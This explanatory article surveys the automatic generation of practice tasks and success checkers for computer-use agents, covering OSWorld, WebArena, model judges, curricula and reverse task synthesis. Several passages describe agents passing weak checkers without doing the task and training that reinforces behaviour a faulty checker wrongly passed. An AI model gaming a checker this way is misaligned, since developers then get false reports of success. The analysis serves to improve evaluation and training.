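# Automatic generation of interface tasks together with their success checkers

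## What does a practice task for an interface agent consist of?

An interface agent is an AI model that operates software as a person does, by looking at the screen and clicking, typing and scrolling. It is also called a GUI (graphical user interface) agent or a computer-use agent. These agents learn largely by attempting tasks on a website, phone or desktop computer, and after each attempt something has to decide whether the task was done. For a long time people wrote both the tasks and the programs that check them. Language models now write many of both, thousands at a time, and the value of the practice depends largely on whether each task and its checker match.

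At every step the agent receives an observation and returns an action. In *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a widely used set of desktop test tasks, the observation is a screenshot of the whole desktop. The agent can also receive an accessibility tree, a structured text list of the elements on screen with their names and positions. Its action is a line of Python that moves the mouse or presses keys, such as a click at pixel (300, 540). Three special actions let it wait, declare the task finished or declare it impossible. An attempt ends when the agent makes either declaration or runs out of steps. The original experiments allowed 15 steps.

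The screen shows an agent only part of the state that matters to its task. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of acting on incomplete information. The hidden state includes files, databases, application memory and network conditions, which the agent can infer only from what it observes. For example, a spreadsheet can look correct on screen while the file on disk is still the old version.

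### Instruction, initial state, checker

In *CUA-Gym*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) write a practice task as a tuple (t, s, r). The instruction t is in ordinary language, and the initial state s is a reproducible condition of the environment from which the agent starts. The checker r maps the state after the attempt to a number between 0 and 1. In the simplest case, it returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

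A small office task might have the instruction "Format column D as euros with two decimals and a thousands separator, and save the file." The initial state is a virtual machine with a sales workbook open in a spreadsheet program, where column D holds numbers such as 1234.5 with no currency format. The task generator also builds a reference state, which is a finished state that a correct checker must accept (some papers call it the golden state). Here it is the same workbook, saved under the same name, with the same numbers in column D now displayed in the form €1,234.50. Only the display should change, so an agent fails if it multiplies the amounts by an exchange rate or retypes them as text.

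The first of two bad checkers for this task tests only whether the file has a newer modification time, so it passes any attempt that saved the file. An agent that opens the workbook, presses Ctrl+S and stops will pass. Passing an attempt that did not do the task is called a false acceptance.

The other checker is too strict. Spreadsheet programs store the look of a cell as a short format code, and this checker accepts only `[$€-2] #,##0.00`. An agent that picks the German euro format from the menu gets `#,##0.00 [$€-407]`, which puts the euro sign after the number. The agent has done what the instruction asked, but the checker fails it, which is a false rejection. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), which covers repairs to the OSWorld tasks, describes similar faults found in practice. Some checkers had to be changed to ignore "$" signs in currency cells, and others marked down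 formulas that were different in form but equivalent in function.

Both bad checkers reject the initial state and accept the reference state, so a generator that tested them only on those two states would keep both. They make their errors on other states that an agent might leave behind, and there is no list of those states to test against.

The three parts also have to agree with one another, and any two can be mismatched. The instruction may not fit the initial state. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes an OSWorld task about the battery percentage on a virtual machine that has no battery data. The instruction may also leave open a choice for which the checker accepts only one option. XLANG Lab cites a request to join two data files that didn't mention what to do with the second header row, so several results were equally right. Finally,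 the initial state may already satisfy the checker, so that an agent passes without doing anything, as it would if column D started out in euros.

### What a checker can and cannot observe

A state checker is a program that inspects files, databases or settings after the agent has stopped. In OSWorld, a "getter" function fetches the relevant part of the final state and an evaluator function tests it. To check whether an agent has deleted Amazon's cookies, the getter retrieves the cookie data from the virtual machine and the evaluator searches it for Amazon's. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) does much the same for websites. It hosts its own copies of a shop, a discussion forum, a GitLab code-hosting site and a content management system, and its checkers locate the relevant content through a database query, an API call or a script on the page. For the task of asking a forum whether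 one needs a car in New York, the checker finds the latest post and tests whether its address contains "/f/nyc" and its text contains "a car in NYC".

Such a program can read what never appears on the screen, such as row 900 of column D or the type of value in a cell, but it tests only what its writer thought of. A forum post announcing that nobody needs a car in NYC would satisfy both of those conditions. If the program reads only the end state, it also doesn't check how the agent got there. Wang and colleagues concede that a check of this sort cannot tell a clean edit from a destructive sequence that recreates the same result. In the spreadsheet, an example would be an agent that wipes column D and types all the numbers in again.

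Some tasks require the agent to report information without changing anything, and there the checker compares the agent's reply with an expected answer. WebArena uses three rules for this. "Exact match" requires the identical string, "must include" accepts any reply that contains the expected string, and "fuzzy match" uses a language model (GPT-4 in the original) to judge whether the two texts mean the same thing. *Surfer 2* (2025), a report on a web agent, counts 176 WebArena tasks that use "must include" and 45 that use "exact match". It points out that "must include" can pass a wrong reply that happens to contain the right words, and that "exact match" can fail a correct reply over trivial differences in wording. Neither of these two rules checks the environment, so a lucky guess passes and any damage the agent did along the way goes undetected.

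A model judge is a language or vision-language model that reads the screenshots or the record of actions and decides whether the task was completed. It needs no access to the inside of an application, so it can work on closed software and live websites where nobody can write a getter, and it can accept a solution that nobody foresaw. But it can only judge what its evidence shows. A screenshot of column D with euro signs in the first thirty rows doesn't show row 900, or whether the file on disk has changed. The judge can also misread its evidence, so *Surfer 2* replaces WebArena's string comparison with a majority vote of five GPT-4.1 judges. Voting reduces random error but does little about a mistake that all five copies of the model share.

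The literature often calls the output of such checks a "verifiable reward". Hu and colleagues use the term for any reward computed from observable evidence, including the verdicts of evaluators. They write that such rewards are easier to audit than free-form preference labels, but caution against assuming that they are complete or impossible to game.

### How a verdict becomes training

The simpler use of a verdict is to filter training data. A capable model attempts many tasks, the developers keep only the trajectories (full records of what the agent saw and did) that pass, and a second model learns to imitate them. Wang and colleagues prepared their agents this way with 3,578 successful trajectories from Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each wrong verdict either adds a bad demonstration to the training set or discards a good one.

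Reinforcement learning also uses the failed attempts. In the family of methods now common for interface agents, the agent attempts a task several times from the same initial state, and training compares the attempts. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known version, Group Relative Policy Optimization, which gives each attempt an "advantage" based on this comparison.

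Â = (r − μ) / σ

where r is its own reward and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes the actions in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely.

If the agent tries the euro task eight times and the checker passes two attempts, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each pass has an advantage of about +1.73 and each fail about −0.58. With the over-strict checker, an attempt that chose the German format gets the same −0.58 as one that never touched the column. If all eight attempts pass or all fail, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from them.

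Each attempt gets a single score. Hu and colleagues report that attempts typically take 50 to 200 steps with no reward until the end, so usually no other signal can correct a wrong verdict. The comparison also requires every attempt to start from the same state, which is a large part of why live websites are poorly suited to training. Logins, rate limits and changing content prevent developers from setting, inspecting or restoring the state.

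### Why hand-written tasks are scarce

Nine computer science students needed more than three months to write the 369 tasks of OSWorld. Xie and colleagues put the total at about 1,800 hours, or nearly five hours a task. On average, setting up a task's initial state took about one hour, and writing and examining its checker took about two. The tasks are hard to mass-produce because they have so little in common. They use 302 different initial states and 134 different evaluation functions.

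WebArena's 812 tasks come from 241 templates with slots to fill, such as "create a {site} account identical to my {other site} one". Zhou and colleagues still wrote the instructions themselves, had two people answer every question and a third settle disagreements, and left the state checks to the three authors who were proficient in JavaScript. Annotation took over 300 hours for *WebChoreArena* (2025), a collection of more tedious tasks modelled on WebArena.

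The OSWorld team spent more than 400 hours on four rounds of checks before release, but users still reported about 300 problems over the next fifteen months. About ten people then spent two months on repairs. XLANG Lab, which maintains the benchmark, concluded that "providing reliable rewards consumes more human resources than we imagined".

Training needs far more tasks than testing does. The reinforcement learning set in *CUA-Gym* has 10,858 tasks. People would need about 53,000 hours to write that many at OSWorld's rate of nearly five hours each, or about 26 working years for one person. Developers can't just train on the benchmarks either, because an agent's score on tasks it has already practised is a poor measure of its ability on new ones.

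### What the benchmark scores measure

OSWorld-Verified, released in July 2025, is the repaired version of OSWorld. XLANG Lab mostly changed the checkers and kept the original instructions where it could. The score is essentially the percentage of tasks for which a checker accepts the final state of an Ubuntu machine after the agent has used it, though some checkers give partial credit. A few tasks are impossible by design, and the agent passes them by declaring them impossible. Eight others depend on Google Drive and can fail before the agent acts, according to a notice on XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* project page.

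Students who had never used the software completed 72.36% of the original tasks. By 2026 the best systems had scored higher. Wang and colleagues list GPT-5.5 at 78.7%, against 54.5% for the smaller of the two open models they went on to train. The human figure predates the repairs, so it is not strictly comparable with these scores. OSWorld 2.0 is a different, much harder test, with 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, according to Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page.

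*VisualAgentBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 WebArena tasks drawn from different templates. It leaves out tasks that span several websites and corrects faulty answers or judging rules in 39 tasks (the paper also gives the number as 30). It keeps WebArena's answer comparisons and state checks, and scores only the outcome. Several training projects for web agents report results on it, including WebRL and Plan-and-Act. *WebATLAS* (2025) reads too much into the 78% human success rate on WebArena when it justifies using the smaller set by arguing that many of the original tasks cannot be done. Zhou and colleagues traced half of the human failures to misread instructions and incomplete answers or actions, and in the rest people had gone further off target.

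Even the cleaned-up sets have faults in their checkers. Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, had people review GPT-5.5's failures and found that the checker had missed between 5.45 and 8.49 percentage points of success. Dong and colleagues reviewed 150 recorded failures on five benchmarks, including OSWorld-Verified, and judged 15.3% of the verdicts wrong. Both teams looked only at failures, so neither figure covers false acceptances. A gap of two or three points between agents on these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that one is better, especially if one of them words correct answers in a way that the string rules reject.

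### Three orders of work

A pipeline that generates (t, s, r) automatically has to begin with one part and fit the others to it. If it starts with the task, a model writes a request such as "format column D as euros", and other models then build a workbook in which the request makes sense and a program that checks the result. This gives the most control over what the agent practises, but the software may be unable to fulfil some requests.

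Task generation can also start with exploration. For example, an agent tries out actions in a spreadsheet program and formats a column as euros, and a model then writes an instruction to match. This backward derivation, which some papers call reverse task synthesis, yields tasks that are feasible in principle, because an agent has already carried them out. But the instruction may misdescribe what the agent did, and the task still needs a checker.

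A model can also write the application itself before any task exists. The spreadsheet program is then a small imitation that keeps its cell formats in a data store the developers designed, so a checker can query them directly and a reset takes one command. The agent has to apply what it learns there to the real program, which has hundreds of menus and several ways of writing a euro sign.

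## How does a model choose what the agent should practise next?

When a pipeline starts with the task, a model called the proposer writes the instructions, and a curriculum sets which tasks the agent practises and when. Poor choices waste machine time, because every attempt ties up a running browser, phone or virtual machine. In *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026), Beechey, Yuen and colleagues train a phone agent on Android devices in the cloud, and they report that the main bottleneck is waiting for those devices rather than the model's computation.

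### What the proposer sees and what it writes

A proposer can work from as little as a website's name. *Proposer-Agent-Evaluator (PAE)* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gave its proposer only the names of sites such as Amazon, because a large model has already learned from pretraining what people do there. One variant added ten screenshots per site from recordings of people using it. The screenshots made little difference. The agent that practised tasks proposed with them completed 25.7% of a simplified WebArena test, compared with 24.6% when the proposer had names alone.

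Other proposers read the page itself. *WILBUR* (2024) generates its goals from the DOM, the structured text from which a browser draws a page. In a second round, the proposer is also given its earlier goals so that the new ones are more varied and harder. In *SkillWeaver* (2025), GPT-4o proposes something to do on the starting page and can add a question about the page where the agent ends up. *SkillWeaver* runs 160 rounds on each site, and each round either tries a new skill or tests one the agent already has.

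Desktop programs have many functions that no single screenshot shows. *UI-Mate* (Tencent Hy Frontier Team, 2026) therefore draws tasks for its desktop agent from four sources. It takes everyday tasks from open datasets of computer use, breaks failed or stalled attempts into smaller tasks, and writes tasks around real documents and static websites. It also uses each application's specifications to list its functions, so that rarely used operations get tasks too.

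In the simplest case, the proposer outputs only one sentence. PAE works on existing websites, so the initial state is whatever the site shows, and the same judge covers every task. A desktop pipeline also has to supply the files a task needs. For a task such as formatting column D as euros, a model in UI-Mate's pipeline works out that a workbook is needed, then either writes code to create one or copies a real one from an index of open-source files. The team prefers real files where it can find them, because generated ones tend to be shorter and more alike and may contain placeholders, which gives the agent shortcuts that real work doesn't offer. For reinforcement learning tasks, the pipeline also has to produce a reference state and a checker.

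Proposers also write impossible tasks, such as looking up another user's protected information. PAE relies on the proposer's knowledge of the site to keep these rare. Its agent imitates only successful attempts, so an impossible task just wastes computation, unless the judge passes an attempt by mistake. In UI-Mate, a model judge examines the setup and the first screen before assessing the agent's behaviour, and rejects tasks that are ambiguous, infeasible, inconsistent with their files or already complete.

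Duplicates are harder to spot, because two instructions can share almost no words and still use the same menu item. UI-Mate matches each instruction against an inventory of operations, so ten rewordings of the euro task count as ten examples of one operation.

### Four systems from 2024 and 2025

PAE is the simplest version of the loop. Claude 3 Sonnet writes tasks for a site, and the agent, a version of the open model LLaVA-1.6, attempts them in a browser with at most ten steps each. Claude 3 Sonnet then looks at the last three screenshots and the agent's answer and returns 1 or 0. The agent trains to imitate the attempts that got a 1, and the loop repeats. Claude 3 Sonnet stays the same throughout, both as task writer and as judge.

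Before the loop began, the agents had already learned from Claude 3 Sonnet's trajectories on 85 other websites. Practice then raised the 7-billion-parameter agent's score on WebVoyager, a set of tasks on live websites, from 14.9% to 22.3%, and the 34-billion-parameter agent's from 22.2% to 33.0%. On 500 generated tasks from websites outside the loop, the smaller agent's score rose from 9.1% to 16.3%.

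Claude 3 Sonnet produced the WebVoyager scores and was also the judge in training, so an agent that had learned to exploit its mistakes would also score well. Human reviewers looked at 200 trajectories per method and disagreed with the judge on 8.6% of them. The simplified WebArena test is more independent because its checkers are programs. On that test, practice raised the smaller agent's score from 18.0% to 24.6%.

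Zhou and colleagues also had Claude 3 Sonnet write a checking program for each task, which worked worse than judging the final screenshots. The programs often tested for web addresses that did not exist, so the agent could not pass most of the tasks. Judging each step separately worked even worse. The judge approved too many steps, and the agent ended up performing worse than when it started.

*WebRL* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) added a curriculum that creates new tasks from the agent's failures. *AutoGLM* (2024), a report on agents trained this way, describes the procedure on WebArena. A model rewrites a failed instruction into a simpler or more complicated one, and a critic filters the results to produce the tasks for the next training phase. The critic learns during training to predict how likely the agent is to succeed. WebRL keeps a new task only if that prediction is between 0.05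 and 0.75, which removes tasks that look hopeless and tasks the agent has nearly mastered. The agent could forget what it learned earlier as the tasks change between phases, so WebRL also limits how much each update can change the model.

On WebArena-Lite, WebRL raised the open model GLM-4-9B from 6.1% to 43.0%, but the model scored 6.1% before any training on web tasks. *AutoGLM* reports that it scored 22.4% after imitating about 1,000 demonstrations from VisualAgentBench. Practice on evolving tasks therefore accounts for about 20 points of the gain, and demonstrations for the other 16.

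ZeroGUI (Yang, Su and colleagues, 2025) applied the loop to desktops and phones. A vision-language model proposes tasks that fit a screenshot of the current state, and a model judge supplies the rewards. The agent practises these generated tasks first and then the test tasks themselves, still with the judge's verdicts in place of the benchmark's checkers. On OSWorld, success rates rose by a relative 14% for UI-TARS-7B and 63% for Aguvis-7B, a weaker agent. Scores after the second stage are a poor measure of how an agent would handle new tasks, because it has already practised the ones in the test.

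SEAgent, also from 2025, is meant for software that the agent has not used before. Sun, Liu and colleagues gave it a curriculum generator, a separate language model that updates a written guide to the application as the agent practises and sets tasks that start simple and become more complex. SEAgent's judge assesses each attempt step by step, so training can discourage particular mistakes as well as reinforce steps that worked. Across five OSWorld applications, the success rate rose from 11.3% for UI-TARS to 34.5% for SEAgent.

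All of these systems used a model judge to reward the agent. Programs have since replaced model judges for much of this work in environments that developers control. Each of UI-Mate's reinforcement learning tasks has its own model-written state checker, which must reject the initial state and accept the reference state. Better access to the environment probably explains part of the improvement since PAE, where Claude 3 Sonnet had to guess at web addresses. UI-Mate's generator builds the state that the checker reads.

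Beechey and colleagues still rely on a model judge for phone apps whose internal state a program can't read, and UI-Mate uses one to select trajectories for imitation.

### Why difficulty matters

A group of attempts teaches nothing when all of them get the same verdict, and the difficulty of the task determines how often that happens. Suppose the agent succeeds with probability p on each of N independent attempts. All of them succeed with probability p^N and all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the share of groups that teach nothing is

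p^N + (1 − p)^N

| Success rate per attempt | 4 attempts | 8 attempts | 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.8% | 0.003% |
| 20% or 80% | 41% | 17% | 3% |
| 10% or 90% | 66% | 43% | 19% |
| 5% or 95% | 81% | 66% | 44% |
| 1% or 99% | 96% | 92% | 85% |

With eight attempts per group, nearly every group is useful at a success rate of 50%, but two thirds are wasted at 5%. Doubling the attempts to sixteen cuts the waste at 5% to 44%, but yields fewer useful groups per hundred attempts (about 3.5, against 4.2). Picking tasks with success rates closer to 50% produces a useful group in far fewer attempts.

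Real tasks tend to fall at the ends of this table. *Hippo* (2026) reports eight attempts per task on four WebArena sites, with an average success rate of 64.3% for a single attempt. If every task had that same chance, at least one of eight attempts would succeed on 99.97% of tasks, but the agent solved only 73.6% of them. On the remaining quarter, all eight attempts failed, so comparing those attempts would have given the agent nothing to learn from. *Hippo* stores lessons from the attempts in a memory that the agent can consult later, rather than training the model's weights. These memories raised the success rate by 23.0 points when they came from tasks where most attempts had succeeded, by 13.0 points when most had failed, and by 3.3 points when all had failed.

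The formula treats easy and hard tasks alike, but the agent learns different things from them. If one attempt out of eight succeeds, that success gets an advantage of +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. If one out of eight fails, the failure gets −2.65. The single unusual attempt dominates the update in both cases, but the agent has far more room to improve on the hard task. Dividing by the standard deviation causes this amplification when nearly all attempts have the same outcome, so UI-Mate omits that step. Beechey and colleagues write that practice works best on tasks with a low but non-zero success rate. They chose their tasks accordingly, but none of the six experiments they describe compares tasks of different difficulty.

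Selecting tasks by success rate can also keep impossible tasks whose checkers are faulty. If the checker is sound, the agent always fails an impossible task, and a filter can drop it. But if a faulty checker passes 5% of the attempts, about a third of the groups of eight attempts contain both passes and failures, and the task looks like a hard one that the agent is just beginning to learn. The filter then keeps the task, and training reinforces the behaviour that the checker wrongly passed.

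### How UI-Mate balances its supply of tasks

A success rate measures how hard a task is, but not whether the agent has already practised many similar ones. UI-Mate tracks this with a three-level capability tree, which divides each application into broad capabilities and those into single operations. The euro task might belong under the spreadsheet program, then cell formatting, then currency formats. The team builds the tree from application documentation, then adds operations found in training instructions. Work that connects applications, such as copying figures from a spreadsheet into an email, has its own section.

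The pipeline compares the number of tasks at each point in the tree with a target, then generates more where there are too few and samples them less often where there are too many. If a capability has plenty of tasks but the agent rarely succeeds at them, or the filter rejects most of the trajectories, the team takes this as a sign of defects in the tasks or their environments. That is a reasonable guess, but a very hard operation would produce the same figures. The pipeline controls task length separately, since a large supply of short tasks could otherwise hide a shortage of long ones.

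During reinforcement learning the set of tasks is fixed, and a sampler decides how often the agent practises each application domain. One part of each batch follows the overall mix of tasks. The other part goes to weak domains, which the sampler identifies from recent attempts. A domain d counts as weak when

p̄ − p̂_d ≥ δ

where p̂_d is its success rate, p̄ is the success rate over all domains with reliable data, and δ is a set margin. If the agent succeeds in 60% of attempts overall but in only 35% of those with an image editor, a margin of 10 points would send extra practice there. The sampler leaves out domains with too few valid attempts or too many environment errors, because a crashing virtual machine would otherwise look like a weak agent. Between tasks of similar priority, it prefers those whose recent groups contained both successes and failures, which are the groups that the table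 above favours.

UI-Mate's 27-billion-parameter model scores 77.0% on OSWorld-Verified. That score reflects the whole system, including imitation of human recordings, so it doesn't show how much the capability tree or the sampler contributed.

### Evolving the test instead of the agent

Benchmarks have the same problem as training sets. A task that every agent passes or every agent fails doesn't show which agents are better. *Self-Evolving Evaluation Environments for Computer-Use Agents* (Wang, Tong et al., 2026) presents CUA-SEE, a system that rewrites test tasks from round to round so that they stay informative. CUA-SEE is used to evaluate agents, not to train them.

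The system starts from 100 OSWorld tasks. In every round, five agents attempt them, and the results of three (Kimi-K2.6, Seed-2.1-Pro and Gemini-3.5-Flash) determine how GPT-5.5 rewrites each task. If a task is easy for all three, GPT-5.5 can make it harder, add functions that the benchmark has not yet covered, or do both. The new version must keep the core demand of the original so that the rounds remain comparable. A shared register of the operations already covered stops separate workers from claiming the same one as new. The system discards a proposed task if it would need more than 85% of the 50 steps available, or if the final state would not show its outcome unambiguously.

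Seven scales from 0 to 5 describe a task's demands, including the number of things to change, the precision of the values, and the number of steps that depend on one another. Formatting one column as euros would score low on most scales. A harder task derived from it might involve using different currencies on several sheets and adding conversion formulas, while leaving certain cells unchanged.

Between rounds 1 and 4, the five agents' mean score, which includes partial credit, fell from 60.6 to 47.5, and their trajectories lengthened from 27.4 to 39.3 steps. The share of tasks they completed in full fell further, from about 36% to 16%. However, three of the agents scored slightly higher in round 2 than in round 1. The step limit may explain part of the overall decline. By round 4, Qwen-3.7-Plus was using 47.1 of its 50 steps on average, so it may have run out of steps on some tasks it could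 otherwise have finished.

The number of distinct operations in the benchmark grew 3.65-fold, from 127 in the original OSWorld tasks (round 0) to 464, but it only about doubled between rounds 1 and 4, when the score declined.

The rewriting process uses results from three agents, so it could also produce tasks that are hard only for those three. To test for this, Wang and colleagues withheld the results of two other agents, Qwen-3.7-Plus and GPT-5.5, from the process. Between rounds 1 and 4, the scores of these two fell by 13.4 and 12.0 points, about as much as those of the other three, which suggests that the tasks became harder in general. However, GPT-5.5 is an imperfect control because it also wrote the tasks and their checkers.

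A second mode of CUA-SEE writes a separate series of tasks for each agent to find the level at which that agent begins to fail. It raises one demand after a clean success and lowers that demand after a clean failure. After an unclear result, it removes anything else that might have caused the failure. In principle, a training curriculum could use the same information to choose tasks.

### How much of the loop belongs to the agent?

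Usually only the agent improves in these loops, which developers often call self-evolving, while another model writes the tasks and decides what counts as success. The agent often gets outside help before practice starts, too. *OpenWebRL* (2026) trains a small model on live websites, but first has it imitate trajectories from a stronger open model, because small models often lack the knowledge to navigate the web.

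Beechey and colleagues see this as a temporary stage. In their account, humans first choose the tasks and check the results, then an outside model does, and finally the agent learns to do both. They argue, without testing it, that in the middle stage the agent "remains inherently capped by the static capabilities of the external model". Their own agent practises a small set of hand-picked tasks, with an outside model as judge.

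PAE provides some evidence that an agent can outperform the model that proposes and judges its tasks. When Qwen2-VL-72B did both, the smaller LLaVA agent reached 26.0% on the simplified WebArena test, above the 23.9% that Qwen2-VL-72B scored as an agent itself. Even Qwen2-VL-7B, which scored only 7.5% as an agent, raised the LLaVA agent from 18.0% to 23.1% when it proposed and judged the tasks. Zhou and colleagues explain that proposing and judging a task is easier than doing it. For example, it is easier to think of a product to buy, and to recognise it in a shopping cart, than to find it on the website.

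So an agent can outperform the model that sets and marks its tasks. Researchers still disagree about how widely checking a result is easier than achieving it. Beechey and colleagues hold that on phones the two can be about equally difficult. PAE's attempts last ten steps at most, and the last few screens often show whether they worked. When the result is spread over several files, a judge may no longer recognise success, which would limit the agent however good the proposed tasks are. PAE's agents also still performed worse than Claude 3 Sonnet, whose trajectories they had imitated at the start.

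The newer *RSIAgent* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger claim, "recursive self-improvement", but relies on a different kind of outside help. One model, GLM-5.3, practises and builds up a memory while its weights stay fixed. A different model, Kimi-K3, proposes the practice tasks and verifies the results. On 82 tasks from OSWorld 2.0, the average score with partial credit rose from 71.97 to 78.98, and the number of tasks completed in full rose from 31 to 35. On another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, the number completed in full rose from 33 to 34 out of 67.

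Kimi-K3 also sees the test request while it plans the practice. The gain is therefore evidence that an agent can prepare for a known task, but much weaker evidence that it has learned the software in general. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026), whose title gives its conclusion, uses a stricter design. Across four WebArena sites, it reserves 165 tasks for testing and lets agents learn only from the other 490.

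### Do proposers drift towards easy or repetitive tasks?

The UI-Mate team describes how generated tasks can drift towards easy ones even when the proposer is not at fault. Short tasks in a single application are easy to set up, so they accumulate, while long workflows and recovery from errors remain rare. The filter then keeps only successful trajectories, which favours tasks that current agents can already do. The capability tree corrects part of this imbalance. The team also adds recordings of people at work, because automatic attempts remain biased towards tasks that agents can already do and that are easy to build.

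Progress on a proposer's own tasks can hide the problem. In one PAE experiment, an agent that acted without first writing out its reasoning still improved on the generated tasks, but much less of that improvement transferred to human-written tasks. Fang, Zhang and colleagues report in *WebEvolver* that self-improvement on the web often stagnates, partly because agents explore too little. To provide more practice, they train a second model to predict web pages, which can then replace a web server.

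Making every task harder can also narrow practice. Zhu and colleagues compared two kinds of exploration on four OSWorld 2.0 tasks. Broad exploration alone averaged 65.5%, while a sequence of increasingly difficult exercises averaged 56.5% and left the agent below its starting point on two tasks. Broad exploration followed by the harder exercises averaged 74.5%. With only four tasks, the exact figures mean little, but the two declines suggest that difficult practice can mislead an agent that doesn't yet know the software.

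The clearest numbers on repetition come from CUA-SEE, which keeps a register of operations to prevent it. The process added 113 new operations in its first round, then 101, 80 and 66 in the next three. After four rounds, the tasks covered only 27.5% of the feature categories that Wang and colleagues had listed for the eight applications. Some of the slowdown may come from the design, since every new task must be derived from one of the same 100 OSWorld tasks and keep its core demand.

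## How are tasks derived from exploration that has already happened?

Backward derivation starts from a recording of something an agent has already done, which also serves as a demonstration for another agent to imitate. A proposer that writes the task first has little information beyond the first screen, and can produce tasks that the software doesn't allow.

*NNetNav* (Murty, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples of the problem that deriving tasks from exploration solves. "Delete the first post on r/callofdutyfans" is a plausible request on a discussion forum, but it is not always feasible. On a code-hosting site, a model can ask about Eric Bailey's contributions to the byteblaze project if it has come across both while exploring, but not if it has seen only the landing page.

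### From recorded clicks to an instruction

Suppose an explorer has a sales workbook open, with plain numbers in column D. It clicks the column header, opens the Format Cells window, picks a euro format with two decimals and clicks OK. The recording ends before the explorer saves the workbook, so the file on disk is unchanged. A model that labels this recording could write any of the following instructions.

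| Instruction | How it fits the recording |
|---|---|
| "Format column D as euros with two decimals." | Faithful. The agent did this and nothing else of note. |
| "Convert column D from dollars to euros and save the file." | Overstated. The agent changed no amounts and saved nothing. |
| "Open the Format Cells window." | Trivial. The agent did do this, but it is one click on the way to something useful. |

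The overstated label does the most harm, because an agent that imitates this recording learns that converting a currency means changing the symbol, and that it can stop before saving. The trivial label only takes up space in the training set. A label can also leave out essential information. "Format the column as euros" fits the recording, but an agent that reads it can't tell which column to format.

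A derived task is therefore feasible by construction only if the label is faithful, and the labeller is itself a model that makes mistakes.

### BAGEL and NNetNav

Relabelling is older than interface agents. Hindsight Experience Replay, a reinforcement learning method from 2017, turns a failed attempt into a useful one by replacing the original goal with something the attempt did achieve. *BAGEL* (Murty, Manning and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar idea to web pages, with instructions in ordinary language.

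BAGEL begins with a model that acts on a page without any goal. A labeller writes an instruction for the recording, and an agent then attempts that instruction afresh. The labeller describes the new attempt, and the exchange continues until another prompted model judges that instruction and trajectory match, or until five rounds have passed. If p_k(τ) is the probability of trajectory τ after k rounds, then

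p_k(τ) = Σ p_{k−1}(τ′) · p_label(g | τ′) · p_agent(τ | g)

where the sum runs over all earlier trajectories τ′ and all instructions g. A trajectory becomes common only if the labeller tends to write an instruction that leads the agent to produce it. This weeds out aimless clicking, but it also favours whatever the agent does by habit.

On the ten MiniWoB++ tasks (small artificial web pages) that were hardest for the untrained agent, adding relevant BAGEL demonstrations to the prompt raised the average score from 46.8 to 61.0, compared with 53.0 without the repeated rounds. The researchers then removed mislabeled demonstrations, those that did not achieve their own instructions, which added another 7 points, about half as much as the whole method had gained.

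Real websites give an exploring agent far more ways to drift into aimless actions. NNetNav therefore pauses every four actions, up to 40, and has a model write an instruction for the recording so far. If a second prompt finds that the changes on the page don't match the instruction, the system abandons the episode. Otherwise it stores the pair as a demonstration and continues, so one episode can yield a short task and several longer ones that contain it. This assumes that complex requests break down into simpler ones, so a recording whose beginning makes no sense is unlikely to become a sensible task. On WebArena, this pruning had ended more than 60% of episodes by the sixteenth action.

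The explorer had no goal, so its clicks may be a roundabout way of doing what the label asks. NNetNav has a model choose a new action for each recorded screen, given the label. This removes detours but weakens the guarantee that made the method attractive, because nobody has run the new actions in sequence and one of them might not lead to the next recorded screen. For their main dataset, Murty and colleagues also generated two new attempts at each instruction and kept whichever of the three a model judge scored highest.

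Llama-3.1-70B collected about 10,300 demonstrations from 20 websites, which were used to train the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. The smaller model's success rate rose from 1.0% to 16.3% on WebArena after training on demonstrations from the WebArena sites, and from 4.4% to 35.2% on WebVoyager after training on those from live sites. Much of this improvement probably comes from imitating a larger model. When the small model did its own exploring and labelling, it produced 302 demonstrations and reached 5.3% on WebArena.

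A smaller experiment isolates the effect of exploring before writing the instructions. GPT-4o-mini generated the same number of demonstrations with each order. Agents that learned from instruction-first data scored 4.2% on WebArena, and those that learned from NNetNav data scored 7.2%. A third group learned from NNetNav's instructions paired with new attempts at them instead of the original recordings, and scored 6.0%. Better instructions therefore account for more than half of the difference on WebArena, and the recordings for the rest. On MiniWoB++, the scores were 28% with instruction-first data, 48% with NNetNav data and 36% for the third group.

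### OS-Genesis, step by step

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *OS-Genesis*, start from single actions instead of whole recordings, and call their method reverse task synthesis.

1. A rule-based program works through a phone app or website, clicking, typing and scrolling. GPT-4o supplies text for the input fields. Every action yields a triple, ⟨screen before, action, screen after⟩.
2. GPT-4o writes a low-level instruction for each triple, such as "click the dropdown to display options".
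3. GPT-4o then writes a high-level task that could include this step, such as "configure application settings".
4. A model, again GPT-4o, attempts the high-level task in the real environment and produces a new trajectory.
5. A reward model built on GPT-4o reads the low-level instructions and the last three screens of that trajectory, and scores it from 1 to 5 for completion and coherence.

The third step goes beyond the recording, since the explorer may have opened a dropdown without configuring anything. In the spreadsheet, a click that opened the Format Cells window could produce the task "Format column D as euros", even if the explorer closed the window straight away. Only the click is known to work, so the rest of the task is a guess, though a better-informed one than a proposer could make from the opening screen. The pipeline has to attempt the task to find out whether it can be done.

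Low scores do not remove a trajectory from the training set. The probability of drawing trajectory i is

P(i) = R_i / Σ R_k

where R is the score, so training uses a trajectory with a 5 five times as often as one with a 1. Sun and colleagues argue that incomplete attempts still contain useful exploration. In their comparison, this weighting did better on high-level tasks than keeping only complete trajectories. It also means that the agent sometimes imitates an attempt that didn't do what its instruction says.

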